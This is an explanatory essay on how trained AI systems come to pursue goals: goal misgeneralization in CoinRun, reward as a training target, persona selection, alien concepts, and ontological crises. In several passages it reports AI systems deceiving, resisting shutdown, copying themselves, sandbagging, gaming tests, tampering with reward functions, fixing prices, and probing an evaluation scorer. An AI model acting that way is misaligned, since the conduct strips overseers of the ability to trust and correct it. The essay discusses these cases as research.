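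Other games also separated goals that had coincided in training. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Another agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking one up was always useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent acted as if keys were a final goal rather than an instrumental one, routinely collecting all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing.

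Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or can be achieved more often. In CoinRun, where the intended goal is to reach the coin, the agent can make progress to the right at every moment but reaches the coin only once per level.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere. The maze took more variation, and an agent trained to find cheese in one corner kept heading for that corner until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large region. These fixes also depended on knowing which two things had always occurred together. That is easy to see with the coin and the right-hand wall, but it is much harder to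 list everything that coincides with a helpful answer, and harder still to build training examples that separate each of those things from helpfulness.

### Reward and what the system pursues

Reward is one of the things that always coincide with success, so a trained system might pursue it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against assuming that it will. He defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses to get the reward and leave the task undone rather than complete the task and get no reward.

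In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the AI has been processing information about trash, cans and its own movements, so the update strengthens its tendencies to recognise trash, pick it up and put it away. Later the AI learns that the button causes these updates. It could now seize the button, but training has not strengthened any tendency to seek updates. If the AI cares about clearing trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it might train the AI to press buttons instead of clearing trash.

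Turner argues that selecting systems for high reward selects equally for whatever coincides with reward, so training need not produce systems that seek reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. The CoinRun agent, for example, earned full reward in training by running right.

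Theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner thinks they have little bearing on realistic systems. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of every possible state and passes the value of a rewarding state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent trained this way would be bound to travel there and take it. But people and robots learn from what they have done, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

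Turner has since narrowed the argument. A note from 2023 limits it to policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE. He also withdrew the claim that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it, and now says that it makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The argument still shows that a system shaped by reward need not seek reward, but it doesn't rule out that some systems will.

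Language models make that possibility more serious. Turner's argument assumed that an agent learns about the task long before it learns about reward, and he wrote that he had not yet analysed systems that start out as language models. A language model has already learned about graders, scores and reinforcement learning from text when it gets its first reward. If it reasons early on about what the grader will score highly, and its answer scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning too.

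### The tangle of drives and the analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training doesn't reliably produce a system that pursues what its developers rewarded, but draw a much bleaker conclusion. According to Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), they think current methods produce "a complex tangle of strange alien drives" that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, and discussed it at length with Soares.

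Their main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, but it produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that a taste for sweet and fatty foods led our ancestors to eat healthily, until people invented Oreos and Doritos. Technology widened what had been a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them. He expects helpful behaviour in today's AIs to break down in a similar way when they have more options.

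The book also uses evolution to argue that nobody could predict an AI's preferences in detail. Alien visitors who understood human biology could work out that people would crave fat, sugar and salt. But on Yudkowsky's account, as the forum post *And it was surprisingly good* explains, they wouldn't predict ice cream, because bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well. Similarly, someone who knew exactly how developers trained an AI might not be able to predict what it would do if it controlled the future.

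Evolution is a single case, but one is enough to show that selecting for something need not produce a creature that wants it, and Turner uses it to make this point. Evolution is weaker evidence about how far an AI's goals will stray. Carlsmith observes that natural selection could not have attached people's motives to genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. Language models, by contrast, probably acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains them to act as assistants. Developers can also notice that a goal has gone wrong and change the training data, as the CoinRun researchers did by moving the coin.

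The visitors couldn't have predicted the preference for ice cream, but after watching people for a week they could describe it in two words. The analogy supports the claim that training can produce goals nobody foresaw, but it gives little reason to think that people couldn't understand those goals once they saw them.

### Human concepts come first

A language model first learns to predict text. This stage, called pre-training, requires it to represent people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. Their model continued the story by revealing that David had secretly wanted the same job for months, so he wrote her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. The researchers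 call a character that a model has learned to simulate a "persona". In the next stage, post-training, developers reward answers that suit a helpful assistant.

By the time a language model starts training on rewards, it can already tell honesty from flattery, whereas the CoinRun agent started with no concept of coins. Carlsmith points out that a system can have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it, but he thinks having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the system's motives.

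Experiments on "emergent misalignment" suggest how training can draw on these concepts. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks. When asked about other things, the model expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, which have no obvious connection to insecure code. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for a time in the nineteenth century.

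Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would have written the training examples. Bayes' rule shows how the explanation works. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model starts out giving 99% probability to the assistant being an honest programmer and 1% to its being a malicious one. The honest programmer puts a hidden flaw in one program in a hundred and the malicious one in half. After one flawed program, the odds are

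0.99 × 0.01 : 0.01 × 0.5, or about 2 to 1 for the honest programmer.

After a second, they are

0.99 × 0.01² : 0.01 × 0.5², or about 25 to 1 for the malicious one.

A malicious person also tends to say malicious things about other subjects, so the change spreads well beyond code. Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to test a scanner. Both characters would provide it about equally often, so the odds would stay at 99 to 1. When researchers changed the prompts to request insecure code explicitly and trained on the same code, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. A network doesn't necessarily calculate any such odds, but this result is hard to explain if the insecure code by itself causes the misalignment.

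Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the misaligned behaviour inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into "features", only a few of which are active at once. Several features became more active in the misaligned versions. The one with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Misaligned behaviour increased when the researchers strengthened this feature and decreased when they suppressed it. Because they changed the feature directly, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

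Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or evil. The "evil" direction breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Training and prompting act on the same directions, which suggests that training can bring out a character the model had already learned instead of building a new one. These experiments don't show that familiar traits account for everything these models do.

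### The persona selection model

The persona selection model is a general theory based on results like these. According to this theory, pre-training supplies many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and say their own contribution was to name it, collect the evidence and work out the consequences.

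In one of their examples, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with an inhuman-sounding one, "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in its training rewarded this. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the model probably supplied what an AI with a secret goal would say in that kind of text. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of these texts more directly. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

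Much of an assistant's human manner is weak evidence for the theory, because developers trained some of it in. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for the public, says that the company trains Claude to chat conversationally and respond warmly. Human-like behaviour that nobody would train for is stronger evidence. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

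Models also make mistakes that hardly any person would make. Some state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct after all. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to limits in the network that simulates the character. An author who thinks that water boils at 50°C will give a fictional scientist the same mistake. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but using it freely would make the theory almost impossible to refute, since human-like behaviour would count in its favour and any other behaviour would count as poor simulation. A fair test would have to specify in advance which departures from human behaviour would count against the theory.

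The theory also doesn't settle whether there is anything behind the character. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, the network is a "masked shoggoth", a monster that plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons of its own. In the other, it is more like an operating system that runs a simulated person and has no aims. They are unsure how completely the persona explains an assistant's behaviour, and expect the answer to depend on the model's size and training. If the first picture is even partly right, someone could understand the Assistant perfectly and still be surprised by what the system does.

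### Three senses of "alien"

Whether AIs are alien depends partly on what "alien" means. The word can refer to a strange mechanism, strange content or strange generalisation, and a system may have any of these without the others.

A system has a strange mechanism if it produces its behaviour differently from human minds. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that recognises cats reliably but misclassifies specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person. He argues that a tangle of odd circuits isn't enough to make a system alien in a way that matters, because human behaviour also comes from a tangle of circuits.

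A target has strange content if no human would hold it or, in the extreme case, if people have no concept for it. The traffic controller's unlisted family of evenings may be an example. A controller with that target could still behave very regularly.

A system generalises strangely when it does what people expect in familiar situations and something unexpected in new ones. The CoinRun agent generalised strangely, but its target, "go right", is very simple. Emergent misalignment is also strange generalisation, but the resulting wish to take over the world is familiar from history and fiction.

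In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give different kinds of examples of alien psychology. One is that conversations between several language models turn into gibberish, which may be strange generalisation to a situation that is rare in training. Another is that GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other language models judge delightful. This is closer to strange content, because the models seem to share a standard of good writing that people don't recognise. Neither example shows a model working towards a long-term goal that nobody can describe.

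### How alien current models look

In November 2025, Carlsmith reviewed what was known about models that deceived people, tried to copy themselves to other computers, deliberately underperformed or resisted being shut down. Most acted for reasons people can recognise. Some were trying to be helpful or prevent harm, some were trying to finish their task, and some had switched to another human-like character. A few may have wanted power or survival for its own sake. He had seen no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue in pursuit of a strange goal, though he added that this could change fast.

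He also objects to counting only the bad surprises. Anyone who treats a chatbot's bizarre outburst as evidence that AIs are alien should treat the many new situations in which models behave well as evidence that they aren't. This seems right, although we can learn little from ordinary conversations about how a model would act when it could gain a lot by behaving badly.

Researchers often find features inside models that match human concepts, but this is less reassuring than it may appear. Carlsmith warns of serious selection effects, since a feature that responds to insults is easy to name and publish, while one that matches no human category may go unlabelled. Marks and colleagues also worry that features that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those a model learns later. If so, researchers would find mostly human-like features even in a model whose newer features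 were quite alien.

Reports of misbehaviour may be skewed in the same way. People readily notice a model that lies to avoid being shut down, because they understand why someone would do that. If a model steered its results towards a goal nobody has a word for, its users would probably attribute the odd results to error. Carlsmith found some published reasoning from models creepy. He thinks it quite plausible that current models would turn out to have very strange motivations if people really understood them, though he argues separately that some alien AIs could still follow instructions safely.

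Cases from 2026 mostly fit his description. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise a business's profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as many people have done for the same reason. The agents' apparent motive in the July attack on Hugging Face is less familiar. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

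Some models' interest in the scorer suggests that they may care about being scored well. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* mentions "various signs" of what it calls fitness-seeking, which includes wanting a grader to score one's behaviour highly. But most cheating on tests doesn't establish that a model wants a high score. A model asked to write a working program may instead write one that only produces the answers the tests check for. It might want the score, but it might equally want to pass the tests, to finish or to look competent. Even a model that writes "this will get a higher reward" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

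A better test, based on Turner's definition, would offer the model a choice between a high score with the task undone and a finished task with no score. Another test is whether a model tampers with its reward directly. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers led a version of Claude in stages towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model rewrote it in well under 1% of trials. This is evidence against a strong general drive for reward in that model, but later models have had much more reinforcement learning.

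If a model sought reward, its goal would be inhuman but easy to state as "get a high score from the grader". Its behaviour after training would be much harder to predict, because the training record would be consistent with several possibilities. Without a grader, the system might act as if there were one, look for some other score to raise, or try to get a grader back.

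## Translating goals between human and machine concepts

"Get a high score from the grader" is a strange goal, but anyone can understand it. Some systems may pursue goals that nobody can put into words, even when the people who trained them know the exact scoring rule. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes how this could happen at a bank. A programmer trains a program to identify loans that will end in default, then changes the scoring so that only costly defaults count. Finally, she lets the program experiment with accepting and rejecting applications and scores it on the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise sharply, but when the chief executive asks what the program looks for in an application, the programmer realises she no longer knows.

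The programmer could say that the program looks for loans that improve the bank's finances, because training rewarded that. Cappelen and Dever compare this to a human adviser who has studied old loans and now picks good ones. If he said he looks for "loans that will improve the bank's finances", his employers would think he was withholding information. He looks for some property P, and the bank's health is only his reason for looking for it. The programmer's answer also assumes that she knows the program's scoring rule, but a program might be able to revise its own scoring rule.

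For the adviser, P is a means to an end. A trained network may pursue something like P for its own sake, since the CoinRun agent kept running to the right when this no longer got it the coin. If the loan program has come to pursue P in this way, anyone who wants to know its target has to find out what P is and whether people have a concept for it.

### Alien contents

In their later essay *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways in which a machine's concepts could be foreign to people. The content of a state is what it represents. A machine's states might have contents that people lack, or they might get their contents in a way that human thoughts and words don't.

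In their example of alien content, people in a community have started to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a program hospital records, weather data, crime reports, social media posts and traffic records. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some instances: a few hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet. Or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

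The other possibility concerns metasemantics, the study of what makes words and states mean what they do. In the book, a bank's program gives a customer named Lucie a credit score of 550. With different training data, the same network could have estimated her politics or her favourite films, so something has to make the 550 about her credit. For human words, philosophers have appealed to speakers' intentions, social conventions, and chains of past use leading back to the thing named. A program that has no intentions and takes part in no conventions would need another explanation, perhaps one based on its training history. That explanation must also give a reason to think that the facts it cites can produce meaning. Someone who claims that a pet rock is saying "it's snowing" because of where its quartz crystals lie, for example, would need to give a reason to think that crystals could give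 anything a meaning.

These two kinds of strangeness are independent. For example, a machine could arrive at the ordinary concept of a bad debt through a process that no human mind uses.

The philosopher Matti Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* divides alien content further. The mildest kind resembles Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which describes things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. A traffic controller would have a grue-like target if it aimed for short queues until the end of 2030 and long ones afterwards. Eklund thinks languages with such words are clearly possible, but he doesn't count them as alien because "grue" is still a predicate, meaning that it sorts things into those that have a property and those that don't. A more foreign language might have no names or predicates and build its sentences from other kinds of parts.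 The most foreign might have nothing that is true or false, and its nearest equivalent to a sentence might express a constraint on probabilities.

Eklund warns that it is easy to invent a language that only looks alien. "Socrates Plato" isn't a sentence in English, but a language could have the rule that two names side by side mean that their bearers are identical, which is a familiar thought expressed in an unfamiliar way. Conversely, a network might produce ordinary English sentences whose underlying structure is nothing like that of the same sentences spoken by a person. Eklund thinks alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument against them, but he has no example that he considers beyond dispute.

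The mild, grue-like kind of translation problem is probably the one to worry about for optimisation targets. Whatever the format of a controller's internal states, its target divides evenings into those the controller leaves alone and those it acts to change. A single predicate could state that division, but the predicate might be so contorted that nobody could learn it.

### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

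Donald Davidson argued in his 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" that the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. An interpreter who meets an unknown speaker has to work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of the speaker's words at the same time. The only way to start is to assume that the speaker is right about most things, and to match the speaker's sentences with circumstances in which they would be true. This either produces a translation or, if it never works, leaves the interpreter with no reason to think that the noises are speech. So nobody could have evidence both that a creature has a language and that no part of it can be translated into ours.

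Davidson was also sceptical about partial failure of translation, but his argument against it is weaker. Suppose you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and he calls it a "yawl". The two kinds of boat differ in the position of the smaller mast. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. Davidson held that nothing forces you to choose between a difference in belief and a difference in concepts. But he allowed that such differences make sense when you and your friend agree about enough else.

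Translation could fail in several ways. A machine might have a concept that people can only express with a long description. It might have hundreds of concepts that translate well and one that no description captures. People might then see that it is sorting loans and which loans it accepts, but not on what basis. Or its concept might overlap with a human one but differ from it in unusual cases.

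Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that translation must always succeed, even for someone who accepts Davidson's general approach. First, an interpreter might recognise that a system is classifying objects intelligently and still find that no human category divides them in the same way. Second, Davidson's method works only for a subject with beliefs and desires, or at least rational actions, and an AI may have none of these.

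Davidson could reply that a system with no beliefs or desires has no concepts at all. That would be fair as a point about language, but the traffic engineers can test which evenings the controller steers towards without treating anything as speech. His argument therefore can't guarantee that people will be able to say what those evenings have in common.

When translation fails, Cappelen and Dever suggest two substitutes. People can find something in their own language that does a similar job. For example, "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses, and although the two differ in meaning, someone who treats them as the same will manage well enough. Alternatively, people can adopt the alien concept themselves. The easy way is to define a new word, say "gloobish", as "having whatever feature the AI picks out when its red light flashes". But someone who reads no Greek could likewise define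 a word as meaning whatever a certain line of Homer means, and would understand Homer no better. People want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, and nobody knows exactly how they would have to interact with an AI to achieve that.

### New words for machine concepts

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried something close to "gloobish" in practice. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. One benefit is that a new word reminds researchers to check whether a machine's concept matches the human one. If they find something in a network that roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative and label it "sentiment", they are likely to forget that it may differ from the human notion.

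A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. To teach a model a new word *w*, the researchers add *w* to its vocabulary and give it an embedding, which they can copy from an existing word. They then write instructions that contain the word, such as "Give me a *w* answer", and pair each one with a response that fits the concept and a response that doesn't. Training solves

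minimise over E(w): average of L(x, chosen response, rejected response)

where E(w) is the embedding of the new word, x is the instruction and L is a penalty that shrinks as the model becomes more likely to give the chosen response and less likely to give the rejected one. Only the numbers in E(w) change. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word.

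In the length test, the researchers asked Gemma, a small model from Google, for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits on instructions kept out of training. When the researchers replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word they had trained, it met the limits far more often.

In the diversity test, Gemma had to find a secret number from 1 to 9 by guessing repeatedly. Uniformly random guesses would find it within 10 attempts 69% of the time and within 40 more than 99% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 attempts its chance of success was only about 20%. With a new word that the researchers had trained to mean something like "give a different response", its guesses varied much more and that chance rose steeply.

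Both tests put a human concept into a machine. To go the other way, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asked for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave an effusive answer, but when asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The answers it had scored lowest were often refusals. On average, it gave its "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the others 3.2. This showed people a little about which answers Gemma scores highly, but a human reader could have learned that from the scored answers alone.

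The follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), is more informative because the researchers asked the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple concepts in a newer Gemma model, using 2,100 examples for each. They then replaced each word with the model's own description of it, to see whether the description had the same effect. The percentages below show how far each method moved the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the training examples. A figure above 100% means the model went further than the examples did.

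| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked surprisingly well, given that the training examples never stated what the words meant. They were less useful as explanations for people. In one, the model described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", which leaves out that the answers are false.

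When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer", which means nothing in particular in English, cut the model's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym. People would need to see it used before they could guess what it does.

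In all seven cases, the researchers already knew the concept and chose training examples to fit it. Nobody has yet used this method to obtain a concept that people didn't already have. A new word trained on the loan program's decisions might let people ask for more loans of that kind, but they could still be as ignorant of P as they are of the line of Homer.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

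The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, using as few non-zero numbers as possible to keep it simple. They wanted concepts that motivate a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves, so they drew on AlphaZero's search through future positions as well as on its network. They kept only concepts that could be taught to another AI system that didn't already have them, and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They also checked the general method on known chess themes, and found that strengthening the direction for a theme made the network better at puzzles on that theme.

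Each surviving concept became a set of puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. The grandmasters first solved some puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Three grandmasters had 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth had 16.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
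|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 puzzles, 4 to 7, 3 to 5 and 6 to 7. These numbers are small, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement could have come from warming up or from learning to guess what an engine would play.

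The players' comments make it more plausible that they learned something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero first put the bishop where it would provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, which in one variation allowed White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and continue developing quietly. The grandmaster called the provocation "clever". In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero planned to open lines by pushing a pawn in front of its own king, which he called "not natural". He solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

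Teaching sometimes failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but gave the wrong answer to a puzzle on the same concept afterwards. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted the strategies they knew.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break human rules of thumb. The concept behind the bishop move was new to the grandmasters but closely linked to two they already had, gaining space and recapturing. They were also among the people best placed to learn it. Checking was easy because everybody agreed on what counts as winning in chess, and the concepts were means to a final goal that the researchers already knew. With the loan program, people would have to learn an unfamiliar concept without knowing its purpose or having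 an independent way to check that they had understood it.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some researchers expect most machine concepts to be easier to translate than this. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, different learners tend to find the same useful summaries of the world. A gas contains too many molecules to track one by one, but its temperature and pressure predict most of what anyone would care about. If the hypothesis is right, a machine that studied gases would probably develop the concept of temperature too.

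*Natural Latents* (2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. A latent is a variable that a learner uses in its model but doesn't observe directly. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. Then Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: someone could work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

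Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time. Let X₁ be its first thousand tosses, X₂ the next thousand and Λ the coin's bias. Once you know the bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help you predict the second, so the bias mediates between them. You can usually estimate the bias to within three percentage points from either batch alone, so the bias is also redundant. One learner might store it as a probability of 0.7 and another as odds of 7 to 3, but each can convert the other's number into its own form.

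Now let X₁ and X₂ be the numbers of cars in the eastern and western halves of a city, and let Λ be whether the total is odd or even. The number of eastern cars alone gives no information about Λ, so Λ fails the redundancy condition. A learner that saw only half the city would have no reason to invent Λ.

*Natural Latents* shows that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent's latent will translate into another's, when the agents agree about what they will observe. It also gives reasons to expect learners to use natural latents. A system with limited room to pass information along needs a compact summary that mediates between observations, and a system that must not depend on any single input needs a summary it can recover from many of them. But the conditions guarantee only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to discover which of their words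 or internal states correspond. A concept such as "an odd number of cars" can also fail the conditions and still be easy to share.

The hypothesis would gain support if independent learners, with different designs and experience, arrived at variables people can translate. Language models provide weak evidence because they learned from human writing and could have picked up human concepts from it even if those concepts weren't natural. AlphaZero provides better evidence. Earlier work by McGrath and colleagues found human-like chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. But the selection effect Carlsmith warns about applies here too, because that work mostly looked for concepts people already had.

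The idea that human and machine concepts can be translated into each other would be weaker if two systems predicted the same things equally well but nobody could find any translation between their variables. It would also be weaker if machine concepts became harder to match with human ones as machines improved, which Hewitt and colleagues expect. They grant that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human ability, but they think superhuman machines will widen it, because people don't yet know how to do what those machines do. They also point to adversarial examples, such as altered pictures that fool only a machine, and to prompts in which one meaningless word drastically changes a model's answer. But these failures may reflect an unfamiliar way of processing inputs rather than unfamiliar concepts. The AlphaZero study fits both views to some extent, because the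 machine had some concepts that people shared and others that they lacked, and people could learn at least some of what they lacked.

Even if the hypothesis were completely true, it wouldn't reveal a system's goals, because a system can have a concept without being motivated by it. An AI traffic controller could represent queues, journeys and drivers just as people do, but aim at a bizarre combination of them. People could still describe its target using concepts they share with it, though the description might be very long.

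### Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

People also have to convey goals to machines. Cappelen and Dever use the example of Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. If a system has no concept of injury, people cannot simply give it this rule. They would have to find a concept it does have, check that facts about human flourishing determine what that concept applies to, and use it instead.

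Even if designers succeed in stating a goal in a system's concepts, those concepts may change as the system learns more about the world. A system's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that a utility function defined over one ontology may have no definite meaning in a better one. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It can't plan until it has a new definition of its goal in terms of quantum physics.

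Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, since the possible reports stay the same when the theory changes. Hutter's AIXI takes this approach and receives a reward signal as one of its inputs. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, and the signal is only a stand-in for those changes that the agent might manipulate.

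He proposes a translation instead. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁, and let U be the utility function over the states of O₀. If φ is a rule that turns each state of O₁ into a state of O₀, or into a set of probabilities over such states, then the utility of a new state s is

U′(s) = Σ P(φ(s) = r) × U(r)

summed over the old states r. In words, the agent asks which old states the new one resembles and averages their utilities.

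The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on how the two models behave, not on the names of their states. He looks for a φ, and a second rule that translates back, that allow each model's predictions to be reproduced using the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old ontology, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back and get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the new model gives a result a probability of 1 and the translated prediction gives it 1/2, the mismatch is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both give it a probability of 1, the mismatch is 0. A program then searches for the pair of rules with the smallest total mismatch.

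In his worked example, an agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation that the program found, in ten runs, is simple to state:

| New square | Old square it becomes |
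|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new utilities are therefore 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

Suppose the agent had a less convenient goal, to stand on the second square from the left, so that U was 0, 1, 0, 0. With the same translation, the second square of the new corridor gets a utility of 1, and the middle square gets about 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0, or 1/2. No square had a utility of 1/2 under the old goal. This value comes entirely from the middle square resembling two old squares equally. The old utility function doesn't determine whether this result is sensible, whether the agent should want only the second square, or whether it wanted to be a third of the way along.

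The translation is imperfect even for prediction. If the agent steps right from the middle square, it is certain to reach square 4. Predicting in the old ontology and translating the result back gives square 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and the right-hand end almost 0.5, because the old corridor is shorter.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and the search becomes impractical for large ones. Another problem arises when a better model splits one old state into two. Suppose an old model has the single state "the patient is alive", and a new one distinguishes a conscious patient from a permanently unconscious one. If the translation maps both to "alive", both get the same utility. Many people would object, but the designers gave the old model no information that distinguishes the two cases. When they adopt a new theory, designers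 may have to decide what they value, not just find the nearest match.

This also matters for understanding a machine's existing goal. An engineer might describe a controller's target perfectly in terms of its current model, but the description could become wrong once the controller replaces that model, even if nobody has edited the goal.

### Goals that physics may not define

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Max Tegmark (2014) argues that any goal based on our present understanding, including "maximise the meaningfulness of human life", could turn out to be undefined. He imagines an AI built to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. It then reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds that there are no souls, so its goal is undefined.

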